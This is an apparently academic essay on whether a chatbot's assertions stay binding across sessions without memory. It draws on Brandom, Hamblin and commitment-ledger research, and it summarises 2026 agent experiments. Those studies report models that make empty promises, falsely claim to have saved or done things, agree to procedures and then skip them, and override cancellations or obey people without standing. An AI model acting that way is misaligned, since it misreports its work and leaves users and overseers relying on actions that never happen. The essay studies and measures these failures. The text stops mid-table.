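Laurier is more cautious. He allows that being committed to a claim might by itself make it irrational to refuse what follows from it, even for a speaker who doesn't acknowledge the commitment. On that view, it would still be irrational for a speaker to refuse what follows from a commitment she has forgotten. But he also sees a case for applying this requirement only to acknowledged claims, since a person who has no idea that her views have some remote consequence hardly seems irrational for ignoring it. He considers both positions legitimate and says he aims to clarify rather than criticize.

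The best reply on Brandom's behalf is to place the "ought" between the speaker and the people she talks to, rather than between one of her commitments and another. For Brandom, a speaker's entitlement to her claim is "always potentially at issue", so being committed means having to defend the claim or withdraw it when others challenge it. If the auditor demanded that Ben justify p, he could fairly answer that he had never claimed it, but the model couldn't fairly say this on either Monday or Tuesday. Laurier might respond that a norm about who may challenge whom needs explaining as much as commitment did. He would be right, and Brandom takes such norms as basic. But anyone who accepts that it would be unfair to make Ben defend p already accepts the norm.

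Ball makes commitments normative in a different way, by defining them as obligations. To commit oneself to something is to incur an obligation to ensure it. A woman who promises to meet a friend for dinner has to ensure that she turns up, and a speaker who asserts p has to ensure that p is true, which Ball says she does by knowing it. Laurier's point about permission is a weaker objection to this definition than it looks. Philosophers distinguish obligations that other considerations can outweigh from obligations that hold all things considered, and only the latter imply permission. Laurier says that commitments don't allow this distinction, but a woman who has promised to be in two places at eight o'clock is committed to both and has to let one commitment outweigh the other.

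Ball's version is too demanding for Ada's purposes, though. If asserting p obliges the model to know that p, Ada has to decide whether a language model can know anything about medical ethics before she can say whether it has met its obligation. Ball prefers knowledge because speakers can run out of reasons for claims they have every right to make. Someone who says there is a goldfinch in the yard can explain that she sees it, but if a listener challenges that too, she may have nothing to add. This is a fair objection to demanding reasons without end, but it has less force for a moral view like p, which people expect a speaker to argue for. The more modest duty to defend the claim or take it back when someone properly challenges it is enough for the argument about memory.

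### Forgetting as an excuse

People who forget their commitments usually apologize. A woman who forgets dinner with a friend may apologize and be forgiven, but if the friend had called the dinner off, she would have nothing to apologize for. Ball relies on the same principle, that people can excuse only what is wrong, in discussing lying. Suppose a man believes a lie and repeats it as fact. He can point to the liar as his excuse, but he needs an excuse because he has asserted something false. An interpreter who translates the lie needs none because she has asserted nothing.

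If forgetting ended a commitment, forgetful people would be in the interpreter's position, and neither the apology nor reminders would make sense. When the friend calls at half past eight to ask where the woman is, the call reminds the woman of a promise that is still in force. She owes her friend a dinner without having to promise again. If forgetting ended commitments, a man could also get out of his debts by drinking until he no longer remembered them.

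This suggests that forgetting can excuse a breach of a commitment without ending the commitment. But in the human cases the person might have remembered, or will remember once somebody mentions it, and the model can't. If "ought" implies "can", as is often said, then perhaps an obligation lapses when the speaker has no possible way of knowing about it. On Tuesday the model can't find out by itself what it said on Monday. It can still meet its commitment to p, because the commitment is to respond to a challenge by arguing for p or withdrawing it, and anyone who challenges p shows the model the claim in doing so. A promise to raise some subject with Ada next week is harder to defend this way, because nobody will be challenging the model when it has to act.

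Milco, in *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, uses Brandom's own terms to reach the opposite conclusion. The piece is a personal blog post that Milco asks people to read impressionistically, but it makes the most direct case against the memory-free claim. Milco argues that a person with severe short-term memory loss, for whom "new commitments are constantly wiped away", could not keep up with the game of giving and asking for reasons. It would be like waking up every day knowing Euclid's axioms but not that the angles of a triangle add up to a straight angle. Milco thinks language models are in much the same condition. They talk as though they were making commitments, but the commitments "evaporate constantly", sometimes before the session is over, so nobody can hold the models accountable.

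The example from geometry better supports the other side. On Brandom's account, a person who accepts Euclid's axioms is committed to the theorem about triangles every morning, whether or not she has worked it out. Overnight she loses only her knowledge of the commitment. It is also odd to say that a commitment evaporates when a model contradicts itself within a session, since the model contradicts itself only if it is still committed to the earlier claim.

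Milco also says that he keeps score on Plato, who can't remember or answer. He regards this as a modified version of the game, possible because he assumes that Plato was playing a similar game when he wrote. So even on his view, a speaker's present lack of memory doesn't stop others from keeping score. He does deny that a language model was ever a proper participant. His worry about reliance is also serious. If a model drops its views whenever a session closes, people who depend on them will be harmed, and keeping p on a card won't help those who never see it. That is a reason not to trust the model very far, but it has no bearing on whether p is still in force.

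The weakest part of premise 4 is its list of ways a commitment can end, which may well be incomplete. A promise to have dinner ends when the person who made it dies, and someone might compare the end of a session to a death rather than to a lapse of memory. That comparison raises the question of whether Monday's speaker and Tuesday's are the same. Commitments can also expire because everybody understands that they will. People at a brainstorming meeting propose ideas and argue for them, but no one expects them to defend those ideas a month later. Users could come to treat chatbots this way, and some surely already do. An avowal would then lapse when the session closed, but because of a shared understanding about chat sessions, not because the model forgot. But Ada asked a serious question and got what looked like a considered opinion, and neither she nor the model said that it applied only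 to Monday.

### Persistence, enforcement and blame

"The model is still committed to what it told Ada" can mean three things, and the argument supports them to different degrees.

The weakest conclusion is that the commitment persists. On Tuesday p still belongs on the model's score, along with r, which the model has now asserted to Ben. The auditor may show the model Monday's statement and ask whether it stands by p. The argument supports this much, provided that the model undertook a commitment and that speakers don't have to keep acknowledging their claims to stay committed to them.

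A stronger claim is that others may fairly enforce the commitment, by insisting that the speaker live up to it and penalizing the speaker if it doesn't. Fairness usually requires that the speaker has been told of the commitment and has had a chance to comply. If a man borrows money and then loses his memory in an accident, the bank may still ask for its money, but it should first show him the contract and give him time to pay. Similarly, it would be unfair to penalize the model for what it said to Ben when nobody had shown it what it said to Ada. Once the auditor has pasted p into the session, she may expect the model to choose between p and r. If it keeps asserting both, she has a legitimate complaint about what it is doing now, whatever penalties are available.

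Blame requires still more. The bank can collect the debt without blaming the man for the payments he missed while he didn't know about the loan. On this point, the memory-free claim is compatible with Bilgrami's view that resentment requires knowledge on the agent's part. The model had no access to p when it answered Ben, so Ada has no good reason to resent it for going back on its word.

People sometimes blame a friend for forgetting, and not only for what she then failed to do. They mean she should have written the dinner down, or would have remembered it if she had cared. Neither complaint fits a stateless model, which can't write anything down for its next session unless a developer has given it somewhere to write. If anyone was careless about what the model told Ada, it was more likely one of the people who decided what the model would keep.

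## What a record does and whose record counts

The auditor knows what the model told Ada from Monday's transcript, which Ada could delete tomorrow. If the model is committed to p (doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis) only because the transcript exists, deleting it would end the commitment. If the transcript is just evidence of what the model said, the commitment can outlast the transcript, as it can outlast the speaker's memory.

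There are three views about what puts p on the model's score. On the record view, the model is committed to whatever the stored text contains and to nothing else. On the attitude view, the model is committed to p for as long as some scorekeeper treats it as committed. On the norm view, the model is committed to p if the rules for keeping score make it correct to treat it that way, given what it said, even if nobody does.

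### Three umpires

Brandom retells an old joke about three baseball umpires who explain how they call balls and strikes. One says he calls them as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. The third umpire holds the attitude view, and he has a point, because the game goes on according to his ruling. But the rulebook defines the strike zone, so he can still wrongly call a ball on a pitch that went through it. Since the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge such calls and have cameras check them, which would make no sense if the calls couldn't be wrong.

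Brandom insists that people can keep score wrongly too (p. 184), which puts him on the side of the umpire who calls them as they are. He sounds more like the third umpire in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000), where he writes that there are no commitments or entitlements apart from people's attitudes of attributing and acknowledging them. The two statements are compatible if the second is about the practice as a whole, and he does go on to say that there were no commitments before creatures began treating one another as committed. In the same way, there were no strikes before people invented baseball, but a single umpire can't make a pitch a strike just by calling it one. Brandom takes the norm view near the end of *Making It Explicit* (p. 626), where he says outright that talk of commitments can be replaced only by talk of which attitudes are proper, not by talk of the attitudes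 people actually adopt.

### A deleted transcript, a forged one and an unread log

The three views give different answers in the following cases.

- **Deletion.** Ada deletes the only transcript of Monday's conversation, but she remembers what the model told her.
- **Forgery.** Somebody fabricates a transcript in which the model tells Ada that doctors should always inform the family before the patient. Everyone who sees it believes it.
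- **Unread log.** A server holds an accurate log of Monday's conversation. Ada has forgotten the conversation, and nobody opens the file.

| Is the model committed to the claim? | Record view | Attitude view | Norm view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No | Yes, while Ada still attributes it | Yes |
| Forgery | Yes | Yes, until people stop believing the forgery | No |
| Unread log | Yes | No, until somebody reads the log | Yes |

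The record view handles the first two cases badly. It would let whoever controls the storage cancel a speaker's commitments by deleting old files, and let a forger create new ones. Counting only accurate records would not help, because a record of an assertion is accurate only if the speaker made the assertion, and then the assertion itself commits her. People also held one another to their word long before they could write.

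The record view is closer to the truth about some legal acts. In many countries a contract to sell land has to be in writing, and a person can revoke her will by deliberately tearing it up. Even so, if the will burns in a house fire, a court may accept a copy. The writing matters in these cases because the rules of the practice give it a special role, which is consistent with the norm view, but there is no such rule about conversations with chatbots.

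The attitude view gives a reasonable answer about deletion, at least until Ada forgets. Its answer about the forgery is harder to accept. If believing the forged transcript were enough to commit the model, the people who believed it would have made no mistake, and once they discovered the forgery they could say only that the model used to be committed. With the unread log, the auditor would create the commitment when she opened the file, perhaps months later, though she would naturally say she had found it. A company could also keep its models free of commitments by making sure nobody read the logs.

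The norm view avoids these results, but it implies that if Ada deletes the transcript and then forgets the conversation, the model remains committed to something that nobody will ever discover. This seems less strange when compared with a forgotten debt. Two friends may both forget that one lent the other fifty dollars. The debt then has no effect on either of them, but if they find an old letter about it, they are reminded of a debt they already had.

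Language models complicate forgery further, because developers can put invented replies into a conversation under the model's name. Suppose someone shows the model the forged statement about informing the family, and it answers, "Yes, I stand by that." The model is now committed to the claim because it has just asserted it, even though the forged statement alone didn't commit it to anything.

### Is the norm view circular?

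According to the norm view, the model is committed if it would be correct to treat it as committed. Gideon Rosen compares this kind of explanation to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, presents the problem as a dilemma for Brandom. If Brandom describes people's attitudes without using words like "correct", the description fits endlessly many rules, because any finite stretch of behavior does. If he uses such words, he seems to assume what he set out to explain.

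Kiesselbach defends Brandom by accepting the circle as a feature of the practice and arguing that it does not undermine the explanation. People's tendencies to approve and correct one another interact, and over time the corrections bring these tendencies closer together. Anyone who calls an attribution correct, including a philosopher writing about the practice, expresses her own attitude and so joins in the mutual correction.

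This relies on people's attitudes converging, and the argument helps little when they don't. But the three cases don't need a full explanation of where norms come from. Rosen's comparison even helps with the unread log. A Vermeer that nobody has looked at since 1700 is still a Vermeer, because Vermeer painted it. Likewise, the model's commitment to p depends on what happened on Monday and on the rules that make such an avowal binding, not on whether anyone has read the log.

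### Why a transcript is not yet a score

Even an accurate transcript contains only words and labels for whose turn it was. Someone has to infer commitments from it, and three kinds of question come up before she can record any on a scorecard.

Ada first has to decide who was speaking. The model's name above a reply doesn't settle this, because a developer may have written the reply. The developer may also have given the model a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user usually doesn't see. Suppose a hospital runs the chatbot and its system prompt includes the sentence "Tell patients that we never deceive them." When the chatbot tells patients this, it is speaking for the hospital, as a press officer would, so the commitment belongs mainly on the hospital's scorecard. Ada couldn't tell from her own copy of the chat who was speaking.

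She also has to decide whether the speaker meant the words as an assertion. If Ada had asked the model to write a speech for a stern hospital chaplain, p would be only the chaplain's opinion. Role-play isn't always so easy to recognize. A user may ask the model to "be my doctor" because she wants real advice, and a scorekeeper who treated all its answers as fiction would hold it to too little of what it said. Ada's question on Monday, though, involved no role-play, and the model answered it plainly.

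The last task is to work out what follows from the words. The auditor may think that a doctor who tells a patient with cancer "It's only a shadow" is deceiving the patient. If so, the auditor will think p commits the model to the claim that doctors should never say this to such a patient, even if the model would call it a kindness. Brandom says scorekeepers keep two sorts of books, one for what the speaker takes herself to be committed to and another for what she is really committed to. The trouble, as with Ada's card, is that the scorekeeper has to decide for herself what goes in the second.

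Programmers run into the same difficulty. *Scorekeeping Model of Assertion*, in the Linglib library of linguistic theories written as code, adds a claim to a speaker's card when she asserts it, and can also add claims that follow from it. But the documentation lists the complete set of consequences as unfinished work. The code also treats a speaker who can't meet a challenge as having lost the commitment, whereas in Brandom's account she loses only her entitlement to it. An auditor who followed the code on this point would delete p as soon as the language model failed to defend it, and would then have no commitment to ask the model to withdraw.

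### Three cards for one model

Brandom calls scorekeeping "doubly perspectival" (p. 185), because every score is one person's view of one speaker. So each scorekeeper has their own score for the model, and no score is official.

The table shows the cards that Ada, Ben and the auditor would keep for the model if they followed the rules. It uses the same letters as Ada's card for Monday. The auditor treats the model in both conversations as one speaker, which is a substantial assumption.

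| Claim | Ada's card | Ben's card | The auditor's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| f (the facts about Mrs. Lind) | committed, entitled | neither | committed, entitled |
| s (spare patients distress) | committed, entitled | neither | committed, entitled |
| p (never deceive) | committed, entitled | neither | committed only |
| q (Dr. Okafor should not say the scan is clear) | committed, entitled | neither | committed only |
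| r (deceiving is sometimes right) | neither | committed, entitled | committed only |

Ada's and Ben's cards have no entry in common, so a score limited to what all three people agree on would be empty. The auditor's card contains every commitment on the other two, but it has fewer stars, because commitment to p rules out entitlement to r, and vice versa.

Given what they have read, Ada and Ben have made no mistake. But Ada would be wrong to keep crediting the model with entitlement to p once the auditor had shown her Ben's transcript. She could then no longer repeat p to her brother on the model's authority, though she could still argue for it herself.

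The auditor has better evidence than Ada or Ben, but that doesn't give her the authority to settle what the model is committed to. She may have missed a session in which the model withdrew p, or read "never" too strictly. Ada was there and might remember that the conversation was about competent adults, in which case p may not cover a patient too ill to understand the doctor. If she and the auditor disagree, they have to give each other reasons, as in any other dispute.

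### The person the model was talking to

The auditor and Ada have read the same sentence, but the model addressed it to Ada. This difference hardly appears in Brandom's account. He calls the relation between speakers an "I-thou" relation, but Wanderer, in *An I without a You?*, points out that "I" and "thou" are only labels for acknowledging a commitment and attributing one. A person can attribute commitments to somebody without speaking to her.

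The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Brandom's scorekeeper is a member of the public who assesses what a speaker says, when she ought to be somebody the speaker expects an answer from. In his example of a trial, the judge and jury keep track of who is scoring points, but the two sides address each other and have to respond. If communication is what happens between the two sides, Brandom has described it from an observer's position.

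Brandom calls this "on the whole a fair characterization" but mostly denies that it is a problem for his view. He argues that speakers who keep different scores can still coordinate, as ballroom dancers share a dance by making different movements. Habermas takes mutual understanding to be the point of language, but Brandom answers that language has many uses and no overall point. He also refuses to explain assertion in terms of what speakers intend or expect, because he thinks intentions and expectations make sense only for creatures that already make assertions.

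That last reply makes Brandom's account easier to apply to a language model. For Habermas, a speaker who asserts something expects a reaction from her listener, so Ada would have to find out whether the model expected one before she could treat p as an assertion in his sense. On Brandom's account, she can put p on her card without answering that question.

Brandom admits that one element of his account, the challenge, is more than observation. *Inferentialism and communicative action* (2002) defends him partly on this ground, arguing that speakers are more than spectators because they take over one another's commitments and have to justify their claims when challenged. Wanderer, in *Brandom's Challenges*, agrees that challenges are essential but finds that Brandom describes them only from the outside. In Brandom's example, a scorekeeper treats one person's challenge to another's claim as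 successful and stops crediting the claimant with entitlement. The challenger and the claimant need never have spoken to each other.

For Wanderer, a real challenge is something one person addresses to another. Somebody who recognizes that she has been challenged can't simply ignore it, because her silence now counts as a refusal to answer. A mere request for reasons implies no doubt about the claim, and she may ignore it. He thinks Brandom's account needs this addition and has room for it.

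On Wanderer's distinction, the auditor can remove the star from p while alone in an archive with her two transcripts, because Ben's transcript gives her a reason to. But she hasn't yet challenged the model, so it hasn't failed to answer her. To challenge it, she has to open a session and put the two statements to it.

Wanderer holds that an assertion addresses anyone who comes across it, even people the speaker never had in mind. On this view, Ada isn't the only one with the right to hold the model to what it said, even though it was talking to her. This is a bold extension of his argument about challenges, but it matches how people treat published opinions. For example, a columnist can't dismiss a critic by saying the column was meant for someone else.

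Other speech acts are less open. The philosophers Rebecca Kukla and Mark Lance sort speech acts by who is in a position to perform them and whom they affect, according to Hanna's (2009) review of their book *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'*. Anyone with the evidence can assert that cholesterol depends on diet, and the claim then becomes available to everybody. Only a suitably appointed person can christen a ship, but afterward the name is the ship's name for everyone. Anybody can say "You ought to do your duty", but the duty belongs to one person. Promises and reproaches are tied to particular people both in who can make them and in whom they affect.

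By this classification, Ada and the auditor are in the same position with regard to p. Either may attribute it to the model, draw consequences from it and challenge it. Their positions would differ if the model had promised Ada something. If it broke the promise, the auditor could report that, but only Ada would have standing to reproach the model.

None of this is a reason to give up scorekeeping. In *Appendix to 'Yo!' and 'Lo!'*, Restall, Kukla and Lance (2009) begin to work out a scorekeeping theory that covers this wider range of speech acts. On an index card, the only change needed could be a space for whom each commitment is to. Ada would leave it blank for p and write her own name for a promise made to her.

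### The records people can get in 2026

In practice, the cards depend on who can access which transcript. Ada and Ben can each reread only their own chats, and not any that were deleted or temporary. Under rules that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, a chat disappears from the user's history as soon as she deletes it, and the company erases its own copy within about 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. Anthropic also began keeping chats for up to five years that year if the user lets the company train models on them.

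The exceptions can be large. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the company had to keep saving new ones until late September. As a result, an unread log remained for many people who thought they had deleted the only transcript.

So the company that runs the model is usually the only party with both Monday's and Tuesday's conversations. An outside auditor needs either the company's cooperation or users willing to hand over their transcripts. There are good privacy reasons for making access difficult, since Ben may have been asking about his own mother. But this leaves the company that sells the model in the best position to notice when the model contradicts itself.

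The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as elevators.

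A general chatbot discussing medical ethics with Ada isn't on the list. The Act requires listed systems to log events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working, but it has no general requirement to store what the system told anyone. A log of session start times and errors might well comply without including any statement that a user could hold the model to.

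## Commitment ledgers and what tests of them show

A commitment ledger is a structured list of who owes what to whom, on what condition, and whether each commitment still stands. A log records only the words, so someone still has to find the commitments in them. Philosophers of argument worked out early versions of the ledger for idealized debates, and computer scientists later adapted the idea for programs that send each other messages. In 2026 researchers gave such a ledger to AI agents, which are language models that can act by calling tools such as a calendar or an email program.

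### Hamblin's commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced commitment stores in *Fallacies* (1970). He wanted to explain mistakes such as begging the question, in which a person argues from something her opponent hasn't granted. Nobody can spot that mistake from the premises and conclusion alone, because it depends on what the two sides have already accepted. So Hamblin treated an argument as a game and gave each player a store, a public list of the statements she is committed to at each point in the game.

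In one of his games, a statement goes into the speaker's store, and also into the listener's unless the listener objects on her next turn. Players can withdraw statements and ask each other for reasons. If a player's store contains both a statement and its denial, the other player can require her to withdraw one of them. Players need not believe what is in their stores.

Hamblin's store is simpler than the score in Brandom's model, because each player has a single list that doesn't mark entitlement. Under Hamblin's rules, Ada would have become committed to p (doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis) unless she objected, whereas in Brandom's model she only gains a license to repeat it. Hamblin also lets a player demand that another resolve a contradiction, which is what the auditor wants to ask of the model on Tuesday. But his rules cover a single dialogue, so the auditor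 would have to add one that carries the store over from Monday.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They treat commitment to a claim as a kind of commitment to act, since a player committed to p must, for example, defend it when someone questions it. How easily she can withdraw p depends on the kind of dialogue. She may be unable to take it back in a tightly regulated dispute, but she can in a looser one, though she may have to give up other statements as well to stay consistent. On this view, how long a chatbot's avowal lasts depends partly on what kind of dialogue a chat is, and users and developers have not settled that.

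### From private states to public commitments

In the early 1990s, computer scientists began designing common languages for software agents, programs that act for different people and exchange messages. They usually defined a message's meaning by the sender's mental state. For example, a program that sent an "inform" message was supposed to believe the content and intend the receiver to believe it too.

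This made the rules nearly impossible to enforce. If one company's program orders paper from another's, the buyer can't inspect the seller's program to see what it believes, and the program may contain nothing anyone would call a belief. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that the meaning of a message should lie in the commitments it creates between sender and receiver. Anyone who has seen the messages can then check whether the seller delivered the paper. As Tang and colleagues recount, the word "commitment" had earlier meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions. The change resembles the one from Bilgrami's view to Brandom's, but Singh's reason was practical, because strangers needed a way to hold one another's programs to account.

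Researchers in this tradition write a commitment as a tuple, or ordered list. Tang and colleagues use the six-part tuple ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, in which debtor x owes creditor y the action α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. Suppose Alice asks the assistant in her team's chat to book the Maple meeting room for Friday once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees.

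| Part | Alice's room |
|---|---|
| Debtor (x) | the assistant |
| Creditor (y) | Alice |
| Condition (φ) | the agenda is final |
| Action (α) | book Maple for Friday |
| Release (ρ) | Alice, or someone she names, cancels the request |
| Deadline (δ) | before the meeting on Friday |

The assistant's promise to Alice is conditional at first, so it has nothing to do until someone marks the agenda as final. The promise then falls due, and the assistant discharges it by booking the room. If it hasn't booked the room by Friday, it has violated the promise. If nobody ever finishes the agenda, the promise expires without a violation. Alice can release the assistant any time before it acts. The assistant might hand the task to another program, but it can't bind Alice's colleague Bob to do it just by saying that he will. People other than the assistant can observe all these events, so keeping the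 ledger takes the six parts and a status that someone updates.

### Promises that are impossible from the start

Tang and colleagues define an empty commitment as a promise to do something after the current turn when nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back.) The agent may not be running at the right time. For example, a chatbot without tools that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" will do nothing tomorrow unless the user happens to write. The agent may also lack the means, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email tool, or it may promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to ask one.

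Their experiment, published in October 2026, used 293 requests that invite such promises, including "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and requests to remember an allergy for next time. The researchers tried each request in five set-ups. One gave the agent no tools, and another gave it basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one tool to the basic set: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between sessions, or a way to pass cases to human staff. A response failed if it made an empty promise or falsely claimed that the agent had already done the task. It also failed if the agent promised something it could do but didn't make the tool call needed to arrange it.

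Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and no information about the software they were running in. In 37.2% of responses they made an empty promise, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done something they hadn't. Individual models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, because it usually told the user that it couldn't do what she asked. It also judged all the responses, including its own, so its score warrants some caution.

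More than half the requests behind the 45.9% figure came from templates that the researchers wrote, and the models failed more often on those than on requests taken from real voice commands and customer-support messages. The automated checker also raised some false alarms, but the rate is still at least 31.5% after correcting for them. Every request in the test invites a promise, which is unusual in practice. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies, and a human check suggested that the true figure was nearer 0.4.

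Requests to remember something caused by far the most trouble. The open-weight models failed on 82% of memory requests but only 28% of reminders when they had no tools and no information about their software. These figures combine a general-assistant role and a customer-support role. The models seem to have learned to say that they can't set an alarm, but not that they won't remember. A memory tool only partly solved this. With the tool, the general assistant still claimed in 10.4% of its responses to have saved something when it had saved nothing.

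Telling the models the facts about their situation cut the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because telling a model that it won't be running tomorrow doesn't make it use the scheduler. Running the checker on each reply and having the model rewrite any flagged reply worked better, reducing the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points when the models had no tools.

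In Brandom's terms, the model is committed to reminding the user, who can fairly complain if no reminder comes, but it was never entitled to make that promise. Calling the promise "empty" might wrongly suggest that the model has undertaken nothing. A ledger should keep the promise and mark it as one that the model has to withdraw or somebody else has to carry out, because deleting it as meaningless would leave the user waiting.

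### What an avowal needs

The tuple can also describe p, but less neatly. The debtor is the model, and the creditor is anyone who comes across the claim. The condition is that someone properly challenges p, and the action is to defend or withdraw p. Nobody else can release the model, but the model can disavow p.

On this description, p resembles a kind of promise that Tang and colleagues exclude from their count of failures. If an agent says, "Once you send the file, I'll review it," the promise isn't empty, because the agent runs again when the user sends the file. A challenge to p likewise starts the model running and shows it the claim.

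| What the model says | What keeping to it involves | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remember next time." | using the information in a later session | stored text that reaches that session |
| "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine." | sending a message at nine | a scheduler |
| "A colleague will call you back." | getting a person to call | a way to pass on the request |
| "Once you send the file, I'll review it." | reviewing the file when it arrives | the user's next message |
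| "I believe doctors should never deceive a patient about a diagnosis." | defending or withdrawing the claim when someone challenges it | a challenge that states the claim |

The last row rests on argument rather than experiment, since the study tested only promises of later action.

People expect a speaker to answer challenges and also not to tell the next person the opposite of what she said. To avoid contradicting itself in Ben's session, the model would have needed either stored text or a stable tendency to favor p. Researchers can measure whether avowals recur across fresh sessions.

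The same goes for many avowals of value. A model that says, "I would never help anyone deceive a patient," can keep to this without remembering it by reliably refusing such requests in every session. But if the model tells Ada, "I'll never bring up your mother's illness again," it has to recognize her and know what it told her in order to keep that promise. The important difference is whether the commitment depends on a particular past conversation.

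### Agreeing and then not doing it

Agents also fail to do things they could have done. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied instructions about how to do a task, such as reading fifty files one at a time instead of passing them all to a batch tool. He tested six models that are now old, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and compared what they said with a log of the tools they called.

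In 60 sessions with the default wording, none of the models read the files individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then used the batch tool every time. But Shin gives the default wording only as "check these files", so it isn't clear how plainly these sessions asked the models to read the files one at a time. When the request said not to read the files in a batch, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, though GPT-4o still never did. In a separate test, a single correction partway through the session fixed the problem in all 30 sessions that used the default wording. The default result therefore probably makes these models seem less likely to do what they agreed to than they are.

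Compliance also depended on the task. When told to, the models recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time but hid personal data before analyzing a file only 4% of the time. Shin suggests that training rewards good-looking text, which includes written reasons but doesn't show whether a step was skipped.

The more useful result for a scorekeeper comes from nine people who read the models' replies without seeing the tool logs and tried to say which sessions had followed the procedure. Their majority judgment was wrong about all fifteen that had. Shin also offers a proof that no reader of the text alone could do reliably better, but the proof assumes that the hidden part of the behavior is independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Even without the proof, a transcript can show that the model defended p, because the defense consists of words, but it can't show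 that an agent opened fifty files.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six games in groups of three to five. Each player first publicly announced a move and then privately chose one. Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least often (29.4%) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2%). The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by switching without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at the group's expense.

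The models did not make these announcements themselves, so the figures don't show that they went back on their word. The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and the prompt told each model what it had announced and instructed it to maximize its payout. In one game, three players each have five tokens and may put some into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A player gets back only half a token for each token she puts in, so she earns most by contributing nothing. GPT-5 departed from its announcement in 83% of the scenarios in this game. A player who always contributed nothing would have the same rate, because the assigned announcements run evenly from zero to five and she would match only the announcements of zero. GPT-5 seems to have followed the instruction to maximize its payout and ignored the announcement.

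Qwen3-30B, by contrast, always kept to its announcement in that game, so the announcement apparently influenced some models even though they hadn't chosen it. Shi and colleagues expect models that break assigned promises to break their own as well. That may be right, but a model that writes its own announcement could choose one it would keep.

They also had another model rate how much each player's reasoning showed awareness that it was breaking a promise. Most of the 20,428 cases received low ratings. But the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning, so not mentioning the promise is weak evidence that a player had overlooked it.

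### Two ways to get a release wrong

To keep its promises, an agent also has to know which ones are still in force. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, also from October 2026, tests this with promises like the one to book Maple for Alice. In each episode, a team member asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition is met, and the assistant agrees in words the researchers supply. In most episodes, somebody then tries to cancel the request. After some unrelated chat, the condition is met.

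The 1,440 episodes combine 15 situations with two policy settings, two lengths of delay, eight tasks and three wordings. The cancellation may come from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, a colleague with no such role, her manager, or a bot. It may be stated outright, hinted at, or given as a report that Alice no longer wants the room. In half the episodes, the assistant's instructions include a policy that only the requester or someone she names may cancel. The researchers used two tasks to tune their prompts and report results for the other six, which make up 1,080 episodes.

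The tests measured two errors. In an unauthorized release, the agent drops the promise on the word of someone without the standing to cancel it, and doesn't check with Alice first. In an override, the agent carries out the promise although Alice or her delegate has canceled it. An agent that never drops a promise avoids the first error but always commits the second, so a test has to measure both. The table gives the rates for episodes with no stated policy.

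| Model | Override | Unauthorized release | Drops a promise nobody canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 58% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

Readers need the last column to interpret the one before it. Llama drops promises about as often when nobody has said anything as when the wrong person cancels them, so it is mostly forgetting rather than obeying the wrong person. One faulty task, which asked the assistant to post an announcement without supplying the text, also inflates the figures. It accounts for every promise GPT-6.1 Sol dropped when nobody had canceled.

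The smaller models tended to override cancellations. When Alice cancels, such a model may answer, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then book the room a few turns later when the agenda is final. An agent can therefore lose track of a commitment even within a single conversation. The larger models kept track better but deferred to whoever spoke. When an ordinary colleague canceled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%.

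Stating the policy reduced unauthorized release to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It did little to reduce overrides, which rose from 21% to 49% for GPT-6 Luna.

### A ledger that the agent keeps

The researchers then gave five of the models a ledger, leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol because it never overrode. The agent had one tool for adding a promise and the person it was owed to, and another for marking it open, released, done or on hold. It could also note who had caused the change. The software showed the agent its ledger after every new message. The researchers instructed the agent to record every promise and every change to one, but didn't say who could cancel a promise. They filled in the first entry themselves because they had written that promise.

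In the table, a wrong entry is a release the agent recorded after a message from someone with no standing to give one. Accuracy is the share of episodes the agent handled correctly, including telling Alice when her delegate had canceled.

| Model | Override, ledger only | Wrong entries, ledger only | Wrong entries, ledger and policy | Accuracy, policy only | Accuracy, ledger only | Accuracy, ledger and policy |
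|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
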